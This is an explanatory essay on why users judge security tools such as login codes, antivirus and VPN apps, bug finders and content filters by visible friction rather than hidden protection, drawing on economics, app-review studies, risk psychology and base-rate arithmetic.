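# Why users rate safety mechanisms by friction rather than by protection

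## What users can and cannot see of a safety mechanism

A safety mechanism is any tool, setting or rule meant to prevent harm. Examples include virus scanners, login checks, content filters on AI chatbots, and permission prompts, which require a user's approval before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a person's computer) acts. A bookkeeper, for instance, might log in to her email each working morning with her password and a six-digit code sent to her phone. A thief who has her password still needs her phone. To use invented figures, if thieves would break into 2% of accounts like hers each year without the code, and the code stops 90% of those break-ins, she will type about 230 codes a year and they will prevent one break-in about every 56 years, or one for every 13,000 codes.

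Friction is the time, interruptions, blocked legitimate actions, slowness and effort that a mechanism imposes on the person using it. For a bookkeeper who needs a code from her phone to read her mail, typing the code is friction, and so is being locked out on a morning when she has left the phone at home. Protection is how much the mechanism reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. The code lowers her yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.2%, so its protection is 1.8 percentage points a year. Protection differs from the catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases a mechanism stops. A politician with a 20% yearly chance of a break-in without the code would get ten times the bookkeeper's protection from it at the same catch rate.

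Users see most of the friction a safety mechanism causes, and they can often count it. *The Psychology of Security*, an article on how computer users make decisions about risk, reports that limiting a shared folder in Windows Vista to a group of users took about nine steps across six screens. Users face such friction immediately, usually while trying to do something else, such as read their email. The safe choice, by contrast, often "has no visible outcome", and its reward is that nothing bad happens. A little friction is hidden too, since a user may never notice that a spam filter has deleted a customer's order.

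The person who feels the friction of a safety mechanism may be neither the person who chose it nor the person it protects. When a bookkeeper enters a login code to open her work mailbox, she is the user. Her employer is the buyer, who chooses or pays for the mechanism, sees an invoice and hears complaints. The mailbox also holds the bank details of the firm's clients, third parties who would bear much of the harm from a break-in and have probably never heard of the login code.

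Protection also depends on how people use a tool. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (2019) mathematically models the sale of a product whose security affects people other than the buyer. In the model, security depends on both the level the seller builds in and the effort the buyer adds, and some buyers get much less security than others from the same effort. If a bookkeeper reads her login code to a caller posing as technical support, the tool no longer protects her, and anyone who investigates the break-in will struggle to tell whether the tool or the bookkeeper was at fault.

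### Why a quiet year proves little

Protection is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the mechanism, and users see only the first. Among 1,000 bookkeepers who use the code for a year, an average of two suffer a break-in. Of the other 998, 980 would have avoided one even without the code, because no thief came or because the thief failed for some other reason. The code protected the remaining 18. All 998 see an inbox with nothing wrong, so none of them can tell whether the code protected her.

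*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that observation can show that something is insecure but not that it is secure. A break-in shows that a password failed to protect an account, but no observation can show that a password will keep an account safe from now on, because a break-in may still happen. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reports using a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record is equally consistent with the password being strong enough to resist attack and with nobody having tried to guess it.

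Bad security advice is hard to refute for the same reason. To disprove the claim that a measure is necessary for security, a critic would have to produce a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that people can always cite new attacks to justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can show that one is unnecessary. So the colleague who thinks the login code is pointless has as little evidence from her own years without an incident as the colleague who thinks it saved her.

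His argument applies only to predictions with no time limit. Nobody can refute "a thief will guess this password", but a prediction about a rate over a fixed period, such as "thieves will break into 2% of these accounts this year", can be tested. Testing it requires data from more than one account.

Some tools make part of their work visible. A virus scanner usually tells the user when it removes a malicious file, and *The Psychology of Security* recommends such notices as a way for a product to prove its value. It suggests that systems could also tell a file's owner about attempts to open it without permission. A login code can serve as a similar notice, since one that arrives when the bookkeeper has not tried to log in suggests that somebody else has her password. Such notices are evidence only of what the tool caught, not of what it missed. They also include false alarms, in which the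 tool blocked or flagged something harmless, so an inaccurate scanner can report more threats than an accurate one, and the user can seldom check which were real.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify products by how easily buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

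The term "credence good" has since acquired two meanings, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). In one, the customer does not know what she needs but does notice whether her problem has gone away. Car repair is the stock example. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine when the car needs only an adjustment, the owner still gets a working car and does not perceive the difference, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). Karni restated the idea with Yen-Lin Chiu in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), where the customer can typically judge whether a repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary.

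In the other sense of the term, the customer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. Organic vegetables and dolphin-safe tuna taste the same as the ordinary kinds. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) calls such products "label credence goods", meaning that buyers cannot detect their important attributes even after consuming them.

Protection is most like the tuna. The bookkeeper wants thieves kept out of her mail, but on an ordinary day she cannot see whether the login code is keeping them out. A car owner can at least tell that the repair was sufficient when the engine starts each morning. But the bookkeeper also shares the car owner's problem, because she does not know how much protection she needs. If no thief will ever take an interest in her account, a very strong check is like the unnecessary engine. Unlike a shopper, who may never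 learn that her tuna was mislabelled, the victim of a break-in often does find out, so users can learn that protection has failed but hardly ever that it has worked.

*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economists' work on how consumers inform themselves, proposes applying Nelson's categories to a good's attributes instead of to the entire good. A login check has to be classified this way because its attributes fall into different categories. Its price is a search attribute, which the firm can read before it buys. Friction is an experience attribute, and a short trial reveals most of it. Protection is a credence attribute, which is nearly impossible for the firm to judge. Sellers therefore have a reason to put their effort into the attributes that buyers can see, a tendency that *An Economic Study of the Effect of Android Platform Fragmentation on Security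 Updates* (2017) describes for phones.

### How long it takes to tell two tools apart

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm is choosing between two login checks. Tool A is the daily code, which stops 90% of break-ins. Tool B requires a code only once a week and stops 50% of them.

| | No tool | Tool B | Tool A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | none | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of a break-in in a year | 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
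| Chance of a quiet year | 98% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Average wait for a break-in | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
| Interruptions a week | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Tool B lets through five times as many break-ins as tool A, but a quiet year, one without a break-in, is almost equally likely with either. If the bookkeeper doesn't know which tool's catch rate hers has and gives the two even odds, a quiet year should raise her confidence in A from 50% to only 50.2%. Ten quiet years in a row would bring it to 52%, and she would need about 366 to reach 95%. A single break-in would cut her confidence in A from 50% to 17%, because it is five times as likely under B, but even with B she would wait a century for one on average.

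Drug-safety researchers face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial, and they use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if an event has not occurred among n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. By this rule, it takes about 150 user-years (one user-year is one person using a tool for one year) without a break-in to rule out a break-in rate of 2%, the rate with no tool at all. One employee will not accumulate that many, but a firm with 150 employees might in a single year. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example with burglaries, where a count of zero is much better evidence when 99% of a city's residents have answered than when 10% have.

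To compare A with B properly, a researcher would assign the tools to two groups at random and count the break-ins. Random assignment matters because cautious people might otherwise choose the stricter tool, and their caution would then pass for its protection. By the usual conventions, the study should have no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good tools (its significance level) and an 80% chance of finding the real difference (its power). The standard formula for the number of user-years in each group is

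n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the yearly chances of a break-in, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the two conventions. With p_A = 0.002 and p_B = 0.010 this comes to 7.85 × 0.0119 / 0.000064, or roughly 1,460 user-years per tool. The researcher would expect about three break-ins in one group and fifteen in the other. Those counts are small enough that a common correction raises the requirement to about 1,700. The formula also assumes that break-ins strike independently. If one leaked list of passwords exposes many accounts in the same week, the study will need more users still.

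Tools with closer catch rates take far longer to tell apart. At 90% and 80%, the same formula gives about 11,700 user-years for each tool. Medical prevention trials are similarly large for the same reason. The *Protocol for the 'e-Nudge trial'*, a plan to test whether electronic feedback in general practice reduces heart disease and strokes, called for about 70,000 people to detect a 10% fall in an event rate of 1.26%.

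Counting only reports of blocked attacks would take the researcher longer than counting break-ins. If both tools reported every break-in they stopped, she would expect 1.8 reports per hundred user-years from A and 1.0 from B, and telling those rates apart takes about 3,400 user-years per tool. Staging attacks would be much faster than waiting for thieves. By the same formula, about 17 on each tool would be enough, or a few more with the correction for small numbers. However, her attacks may differ from the ones real thieves would try, and an ordinary user can't stage them.

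The bookkeeper can compare friction without such a study. She will notice the difference between five interruptions a week and one in the first week or two. Even if the requests came at irregular times and averaged five and one a week, she could meet the researcher's standard of proof after about three weeks with each tool. Comparing break-ins takes 1,460 years of use per tool, about 25,000 times as long.

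After a month or two with both tools, the bookkeeper knows that one is about five times as bothersome as the other, but she knows almost nothing about which protects her better. The claim to be tested is that people in her position rate what they can observe, so their ratings of safety mechanisms follow friction and have little to do with protection. The arithmetic makes such ratings likely but doesn't show that people give them. She might instead rely on a published test or assume that her employer chose well. She might even take the daily code as a sign that somebody is guarding her account, and rate the tool higher because of the added friction.

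## What ratings of security tools record

On Google Play, the app store for Android phones, users rate apps from one to five stars and can add a written review. Researchers can test the same apps and compare the results with the ratings. If ratings followed protection, antivirus apps that miss most malware (software written to do harm) would score worse than apps that catch nearly all of it. An app that gave no protection could still score well if users rated it on friction, as long as it ran quickly and didn't interrupt them.

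Thousands of people paid for Virus Shield, an app that claimed to scan phones for malware. It showed a progress bar and then announced that the phone was free of malicious apps, without checking any of them. On a phone with no malware, a scanner that worked perfectly would have shown the same message. Google later refunded the buyers. AV-Comparatives' *Android Test 2019* (2019), a report by an organisation that tests security software, names Virus Shield as the inspiration for an earlier round of tests in 2017.

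### Antivirus apps

For the 2019 test, AV-Comparatives downloaded 250 antivirus apps from Google Play and ran them against the 2,000 most common malicious Android apps of the previous year. Each antivirus app ran on its own phone. The phone downloaded a malicious app, opened the file, installed it and ran it, and the antivirus app got credit for blocking it at any of those steps. The testers also checked how each antivirus app treated 100 clean, popular apps.

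Only 80 of the 250 apps caught more than 30% of the malware without raising a false alarm. Another 138 caught less than that or flagged too many clean apps, and the remaining 32 had disappeared from Google Play in the two months before the report. The 30% threshold was low, since the malware was so common that the testers expected any genuine product to catch 90% to 100% of it, and 51 of the 80 did.

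About half of the apps that the testers called risky blocked a lot of malware, but only because they blocked almost everything. They used a list of trusted app names, which could include any name beginning with "com.adobe", and treated nearly every other app as a threat. Some even reported themselves as threats because their own names were not on the list. A malicious app could get past them by using a trusted name.

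Most of the 250 apps nevertheless had an average rating of 4 or higher. "Most" means at least 126, and only 80 apps passed, so at least 46 of the highly rated apps had either failed the test or were no longer in the store. AV-Comparatives concludes that the vast majority of users rate these apps on the experience of using them, with no idea whether they offer effective protection. That explanation is plausible, but the testers did not ask any users. They also did not publish each app's rating beside its catch rate, so better apps may still have had slightly better ratings. The test does show that a rating of 4 doesn't guarantee that an antivirus app works.

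Yao, Li and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Security Apps under the Looking Glass*, a smaller study of 100 Android security apps. The great majority had ratings above 4, and every app with more than 10 million downloads had a rating above 4.4. The researchers were able to test 86 of the apps on a phone with six known pieces of malware installed; 32 apps identified all six and 30 identified none. Some of the 30 offered other services and had never claimed to scan for malware, so the true number of failures is smaller. Well-known products such as Kaspersky and McAfee identified all six, and their users may have had good reason to be pleased. But Clean Master had over a billion downloads and a rating of 4.6, and Google removed it from the store on suspicion of advertising fraud.

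High ratings are also easy to fake. AV-Comparatives notes that developers wrote some of the reviews. One of the six pieces of malware that Yao and colleagues used, a fake battery saver that stole banking details, had collected dozens of fake five-star ratings on Google Play. So a bad app's high average does not prove that real users misjudged it. Complaints are better evidence of what real users think, because developers have no reason to fake bad reviews of their own apps, although rivals might.

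### Complaints about VPN apps

The most detailed count of such complaints concerns virtual private networks, or VPNs. A VPN app encrypts a phone's internet traffic and sends it to a server run by the VPN company, which passes it on to its destination. A café that runs the Wi-Fi, or the user's internet provider, can see that the phone is connected to the VPN server but not which websites it is visiting. Websites receive the server's address instead of the phone's. The VPN company can see what the café could have seen without the VPN, so the user has to trust the company. If the app fails to encrypt the traffic, or lets some of it leak outside the VPN, web pages still load normally and the user notices nothing.

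Ikram, Vallina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of the Privacy and Security Risks of Android VPN Permission-enabled Apps*, studied 283 Android apps that used the phone's VPN function, and ran 150 of them. They found that 18% sent traffic unencrypted and 66% leaked the lookups that reveal which sites a user visits. At least one antivirus tool detected malware in 38% of the 283. Because a single tool can be wrong, the researchers also counted the apps that at least five tools flagged, which were about 4%. The ten apps they list from this group had average ratings between 3.9 and 4.3. One of them, Betternet, had five million installs.

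To see whether users had noticed any of this, the researchers classified 4,593 one- and two-star reviews of the 49 apps with more than a million installs. They chose low ratings because they expected anyone worried about security to give one.

| Complaint | Share of the low-rated reviews | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs, crashes and battery life | 30% | 1,380 |
| Abusive permission requests | 0.5% | 23 |
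| Security concerns | 0.4% | 18 |
| Privacy concerns | 0.3% | 14 |
| Malware or fraud | 0.2% | 9 |

The last four rows add up to 1.4%, but the paper's text gives their total as less than 1%. Both figures can be right if some reviews fell into more than one category. Either way, complaints about bugs and batteries outnumbered complaints about security, privacy and abuse by at least twenty to one.

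This ratio is only a rough comparison of friction with protection. Ikram and colleagues left out usability complaints, which are also about friction, so friction's real share was probably higher. But a VPN that crashes also stops protecting its users, and some people who complained about crashes may have minded the loss of protection too.

The few users who raised an alarm did little better than chance at picking the right apps. They accused nine apps, and antivirus tools flagged five of them. The tools flagged 38% of all the apps in the study, so they would typically flag three or four of any nine. All nine accused apps had average ratings between 4.0 and 4.3. The researchers' own complaints had some effect. In a talk on the study, Ikram reported that one developer had removed adverts and tracking from its app after hearing from the team, and that the number of antivirus tools flagging another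 app had fallen from 15 to one.

Wang, Ortwein and colleagues audited such apps a decade later in *MVPNalyzer*, presented in February 2026. They connected each of 281 popular VPN apps and visited 50 websites while recording everything that left the phone. Twenty-nine apps exposed users' traffic, either by letting it bypass the VPN or by sending it to the server unencrypted. Sixty-one apps sent some of their own data unencrypted. In five cases this included the file that tells the phone which server to connect to, so an attacker on the network could redirect the user to the attacker's own server. The audit also found that 246 apps contacted known advertising or tracking addresses.

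Leaks seem to have become rarer. The share of apps that leaked website lookups fell from 66% in 2016 to about 9% in the new audit, and the share that sent traffic unencrypted fell from 18% to between 1% and 2%. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose their apps differently and used different tests for a leak. The 24 apps that leaked lookups in the new audit had 360 million installs between them. One of them, Phone Guardian, requires users to pet a virtual husky before it will connect. Every user sees that step, but finding the leak took a rooted phone and a recording of the app's network traffic. Wang and colleagues report installs, not ratings, so their audit shows that apps with weak protection can be popular, but not what users thought of them.

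### What people choose when they choose a VPN

Reviews come only from people who have already installed an app. *Attributes affecting user decision to adopt a Virtual Private Network (VPN) app* (Sombatruang, Omiya and colleagues, 2020) reports a discrete-choice experiment on how people choose one, with 149 participants in the United Kingdom and 94 in Japan. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented apps with different features, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each feature mattered. One set of choices was about which app to install and another about which to use.

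The app's review rating had the largest effect on installation, followed by its price. UK participants choosing between two identical free apps with three stars would pick each one half the time. Raising one app's rating to four or five stars increased its share to 83%, and lowering it to one or two stars cut its share to 10%. In Japan, the shares were 64% and 24%. British participants would have paid about £3 for the better rating. Charging 99p for one of two otherwise identical apps cut its share from 50% to 32%.

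Friction dominated the choices about use. In the UK, the biggest factor was how much the VPN slowed the connection. An app that slowed it by more than 30% was chosen only 14% of the time over one that slowed it by 10% to 20%. Participants were reluctant to turn on a VPN when their phone's battery was low. In Japan, dropped connections and battery level mattered most, followed by adverts, which the researchers tested only there. When choosing what to install, the Japanese participants would not pay to remove adverts, but the adverts put them off using the app afterwards.

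This experiment cannot show that people would give up protection for speed, because protection was not one of the features on offer. The researchers took the features from interviews with 32 people, keeping mainly those that many interviewees mentioned. Participants had also just watched a video about how a VPN reduces the risks of public Wi-Fi, and could reasonably have assumed that both apps in each pair reduced those risks equally well.

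Many people also use a VPN to reach content that is unavailable where they live. Sombatruang and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of British adults in which 48% of those who used a VPN or a similar service gave this as a reason, and 44% said they wanted extra security. Speed is a good measure of a VPN for someone who wants to watch a foreign television channel, and that person may give five stars to an app that leaks data.

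The experiment suggests how judgements about friction can spread. New users relied on earlier users' ratings more than on anything else they were shown. Earlier users have experienced the app's speed and crashes but not its leaks. A newcomer who picks the app with the most stars may believe others have checked its security, when they have mostly checked whether it works smoothly.

### Reviews that do discuss security and privacy

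Reviews of apps of all kinds rarely discuss security or privacy. *An Empirical Study on User Reviews Targeting Mobile Apps' Security & Privacy* (Mukherjee, Vahdat Pour and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.2 million reviews of 539 top free apps and found that 0.5% expressed concerns about either. *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (Akgul, Peddinti and colleagues, 2024) identified 12.3 million reviews related to privacy among about 1.9 billion Google Play reviews, from which Google had removed the fakes it detected. The share of reviews related to privacy rose from 0.5% to 0.8% between 2013 and 2023.

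Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether these reviews were accurate. They ran each app for ten minutes on a phone that recorded what personal data the app sent and where, then measured how strongly the results were associated with whether the app's security and privacy reviews were mostly favourable. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the figure was about 0.36 for the number of sensitive permissions the app requested, such as access to the camera or contacts. It was only 0.08 for the number of internet addresses the app contacted and 0.06 for the amount of personal data it sent to any one address.

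We would expect this if people judge privacy by what they see on the screen. Android shows a dialogue box when an app first requests a sensitive permission, but nothing when the app sends data to an advertiser. The evidence is weak, though, because hardly any reviewers discussed security or privacy for 483 of the 539 apps, and the link with permissions was statistically significant only when Mukherjee and colleagues counted those 483 as good.

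Reviewers do praise security tools for protection, which counts against the claim that people rate only friction. Akgul and colleagues used software to label the emotions in each privacy-related review. Joy appeared in 53% of those about VPNs and 67% of those about password managers, which store a user's passwords behind a single login. Much of the praise is too vague to show that the writer had any evidence. Reviews of VPNs often said little more than that the app was a great VPN. Reviews of antivirus apps mentioned malware relatively seldom and often praised extra features, such as password locks on individual apps, which users can quickly check for themselves.

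Privacy-related reviews of authenticator apps, which help users prove their identity when they log in, were more mixed, with 44% expressing joy and 12% anger. Some reviewers were locked out of their own accounts, and others said someone had broken into theirs despite the app. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in how some authenticators are built, but Akgul and colleagues saw little sign of these in the reviews.

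When users can plainly see that an app has harmed them, many report the harm and judge the app by it. Reviews from Indonesia made up 40% of the two largest growing categories, requests to delete data and complaints of stolen data, and 44% of those Indonesian reviews concerned loan apps. Borrowers wrote that lenders had threatened to phone everyone in their contacts or to publish photographs of their identity documents. Some said they had never received a loan.

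Reviewers can also be alarmed by harm that does not exist. Games in which an animated pet copies the player's face and voice received 199,000 privacy-related reviews, 60% of them strongly negative. Many of these reviewers feared that the pet was watching them through cameras in its eyes, which Akgul and colleagues call a misconception.

The scarcity of security complaints is therefore weak evidence of how much people care about security. Even people who care about leaks won't complain about ones they can't detect, and people who assume that every VPN encrypts their traffic have no reason to mention the encryption. Reviews also leave out people who never installed a tool or gave up on it early. Other research has found that password managers have usability problems, yet Akgul and colleagues saw few complaints about these problems, perhaps because reviewers are the people who got used to the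 product. Reviews may thus understate friction as well as failures of protection.

### Professional buyers of a bug finder

Companies that buy security tools for their programmers have technical staff and can try a product on their own code before paying for it, so they might be expected to judge tools better than phone users do. Bessey and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe how these customers behaved when Coverity, a company they helped to build, sold them a static analysis tool. Such a tool reads a program's source code without running it and reports likely errors, some of which are security holes. One check, which an engineer had written as a quick exercise, found a mistake in the widely used X Window System that let any local user take full control of the machine.

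By the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed the tool. In a typical sale, an engineer ran it on the customer's code and presented the results the same day or soon after, so customers' first impression came mostly from the reports. False alarms hurt that impression most. According to Bessey and colleagues, if more than about 30% of the reports were false alarms, people started to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Customers also tended to dismiss the whole product if the first three or so reports were wrong.

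A false alarm could also hurt the person who had argued for buying the tool. An expensive product needs a champion inside the customer's company, and that champion usually has at least one enemy there. If a false alarm was funny, the enemy could joke about it in meetings. A bug that the tool missed didn't create this risk, because nobody knew about it.

Customers also counted correct reports as false alarms if they did not understand them. One programmer insisted that the C language allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, which it does not. Coverity responded by dropping some of its checks. For years it did not report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another. Its engineers could find these errors fairly easily but could not explain them to many users. The engineers usually chose to raise fewer false alarms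 over finding more bugs. In some respects the product was weaker than the research prototype it came from.

Upgrades caused a different kind of trouble. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then installed version 3.6, which reported 3,600 because it found errors that the old version had missed. The manager was furious that the upgrade had undone his staff's work, and he asked how the tool could have missed these errors the first time.

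His second complaint was about protection. He had learned how much the old version missed only because the new version was better. If Coverity had never improved its tool, he would have seen a falling count of errors and had no reason to be angry. Bessey and colleagues report that some customers reacted by never upgrading. Others refused to upgrade before a release, when finding errors would have been most useful, most commonly at companies that used the tool to decide whether a release was ready. Coverity tried to keep the change in reported errors below 5% from one version to the next, and ruled out some methods of analysis for that reason.

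The people who ran the tool often had little to gain from its protection. Many customers ran it every night as part of the automatic process that builds their software. The engineer in charge of that process had to make sure that every step finished without an error message. For that engineer, the tool was one more step that could fail, and somebody else would get the blame if it missed a bug. Some programmers were also unconcerned about the bugs it caught. When they were told that an error would crash the program, they shrugged and said that they would get a call if it did.

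This account comes from the people selling the tool, who may have been inclined to blame customers for failed sales. It also describes only one product in the 2000s. According to the same article, selling such tools had become dramatically easier in recent years, as more programmers came to know someone who used one. Customers also have good reason to want few false alarms, because a report offers no protection if nobody reads it.

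Even the tool's makers usually did not know about the bugs it missed. A mistake in an early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays, a very common way of storing data, for more than nine months. Some customers tested for missed bugs by planting bugs in their own code before the trial and asking why the tool had not found them, or by checking whether it would have caught an important bug from their past. Teams that a particular bug had badly hurt the week before were the easiest customers to win if the tool found that bug, but if it did not, the hundreds of other bugs it had found made no difference to them.

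## How experience teaches people about rare harm and frequent alarms

Unlike the teams that a bug had just hurt, most users of a safety mechanism have dealt with its interruptions hundreds of times but may never have experienced the harm it prevents. Psychologists have studied what people learn from such experience.

### Rare events in experience and on paper

A bookkeeper can judge the risk of a break-in from a statistic, such as that thieves break into 2% of accounts like hers each year, or from her own experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people make the same choices either way. They had 100 students in Haifa choose between pairs of options for small amounts of real money. In one choice, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly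 more on average (3.2 points). The certain loss is like the friction of entering a login code, and the gamble is like going without one.

Half the students read the odds on a screen, while the others saw only two buttons, one for each option. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that option, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for money.

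Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Experience also made students less willing to gamble on a rare prize. When the choice was between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a certain 3, 48% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 20% of those who pressed buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction the researchers had predicted. The researchers call this pattern underweighting, meaning that people choose as if a rare event were less likely than it is. People who read the odds tend to choose as if it were more likely.

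Hertwig and colleagues offer two reasons, the first of which is that people stop looking early. The students pressed a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times, with a 10% chance of a loss each time, has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

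The other reason is that people give more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with only 59% for the first half. A rare event is seldom among the most recent outcomes, so even someone who has seen it may give it little weight.

Researchers have since disputed whether people really underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the students had drawn unrepresentative samples and chosen sensibly given what they saw. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The original figures give the objection some support, but the relevant group is too small to settle the matter. Among the 13 students who saw the big loss at least as often as expected, 46% gambled, not far from the 36% of those who read the odds.

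For most safety mechanisms, sampling error would be enough to explain why people give rare harm too little weight. The experiment counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and a break-in is much less likely than that. Even without a login code, 87% of bookkeepers would go seven years without a break-in. The dispute over whether people also discount harm they have seen matters more for the remedy. If people choose sensibly from small samples, figures from thousands of other accounts should correct them. If they also discount harm they have seen, a break-in three years ago will have lost much of its influence on their choices, and they will need reminding.

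People can also change their minds quickly. When they choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, at first they prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they prefer the gamble. An employee who turns on a login check after a training course and turns it off a week later may be doing the same.

Two people can therefore disagree about a precaution without either having the facts wrong. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents who read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 with a doctor who has vaccinated many children and seen no seizures. In an office, the security staff are more like the parents because they read reports of break-ins at other firms, while the bookkeeper, like the doctor, goes by her own experience, in which nothing has gone wrong.

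### Near misses

Suppose the bookkeeper reads her login code to a caller posing as technical support, and the caller mistypes it until it expires. She could conclude that she is easy to fool, or that reading out a code does no harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure. They propose that managers and organisations learn little from these events because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their later work with Matthew Cronin, in which they showed that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful.

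According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and most see them as false alarms until something bad happens. The article compares taking precautions when you've never had an accident to snapping your fingers to keep elephants away in a place that has none.

The bookkeeper is sometimes right to feel reassured. If the caller failed because the firm's system refuses logins from unknown computers, she has learned that somebody is attacking her and that the defence held. If the caller failed because of clumsy typing, she has learned only that somebody is attacking her. She may not be able to tell which happened, since her inbox is undisturbed either way. The research suggests that the wording of a security notice could matter here, because "someone has your password and was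 stopped at the last step" describes a disaster that almost happened, while "Sign-in blocked, no action needed" describes only one that didn't happen.

### Liking a tool and thinking it safe

People who use a tool regularly also develop a feeling about it, and they may rely on that feeling when asked about its risk. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) call this shortcut the affect heuristic. "Affect" in psychology means a sense that something is good or bad. They argue that riskier technologies tend in reality to be more beneficial, because society seldom tolerates a dangerous product that has little use. Yet people usually judge the things they like to be both more beneficial and less risky.

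In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Some students had unlimited time and others had about five seconds per item. For a typical item, students who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk, and the link was stronger among the hurried students. The average correlation was −0.37 for them and −0.12 for the rest, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on their feelings when they have no time to think.

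The second experiment tested cause and effect. More than 200 students in Oregon read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although they had read nothing about benefits.

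Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and got the same result with three of the four kinds of text. Reading about high benefits, for example, lowered the perceived risk by about 0.6 points. The exception was text about low benefits, which did not make a technology seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither study proves that feelings cause the link, because people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad".

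If the result carries over to security tools, people will think a fast and pleasant VPN app is safer than it is, which would fit the vague praise such apps get in reviews. The exception suggests that the reverse is less certain, since people may find a slow app useless without thinking it dangerous.

### Why most alarms are false

Alarms can be frequent even when harm is rare, and the rarity of harm makes most of them false. Suppose a content filter checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, or the share of all requests that are harmful, is then 0.01%. The filter's catch rate is 90%, so it stops 90 of the harmful requests. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is only 0.5%, but that amounts to about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of the filter's roughly 5,090 blocks, or 1.8%, are correct.

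The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes and the other two stay the same.

| Change to the example | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
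|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Catch rate rises to 100% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Catch rate falls to 50% | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Base rate rises to 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |

Catching every harmful request would barely raise the share of the filter's blocks that are correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to block only one in about 11,000 harmless requests. The last row shows the same filter as the first, used where harmful requests are a hundred times as common. There, about two-thirds of its blocks are correct.

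Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave ten entries each, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. If a detector caught all 20 and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

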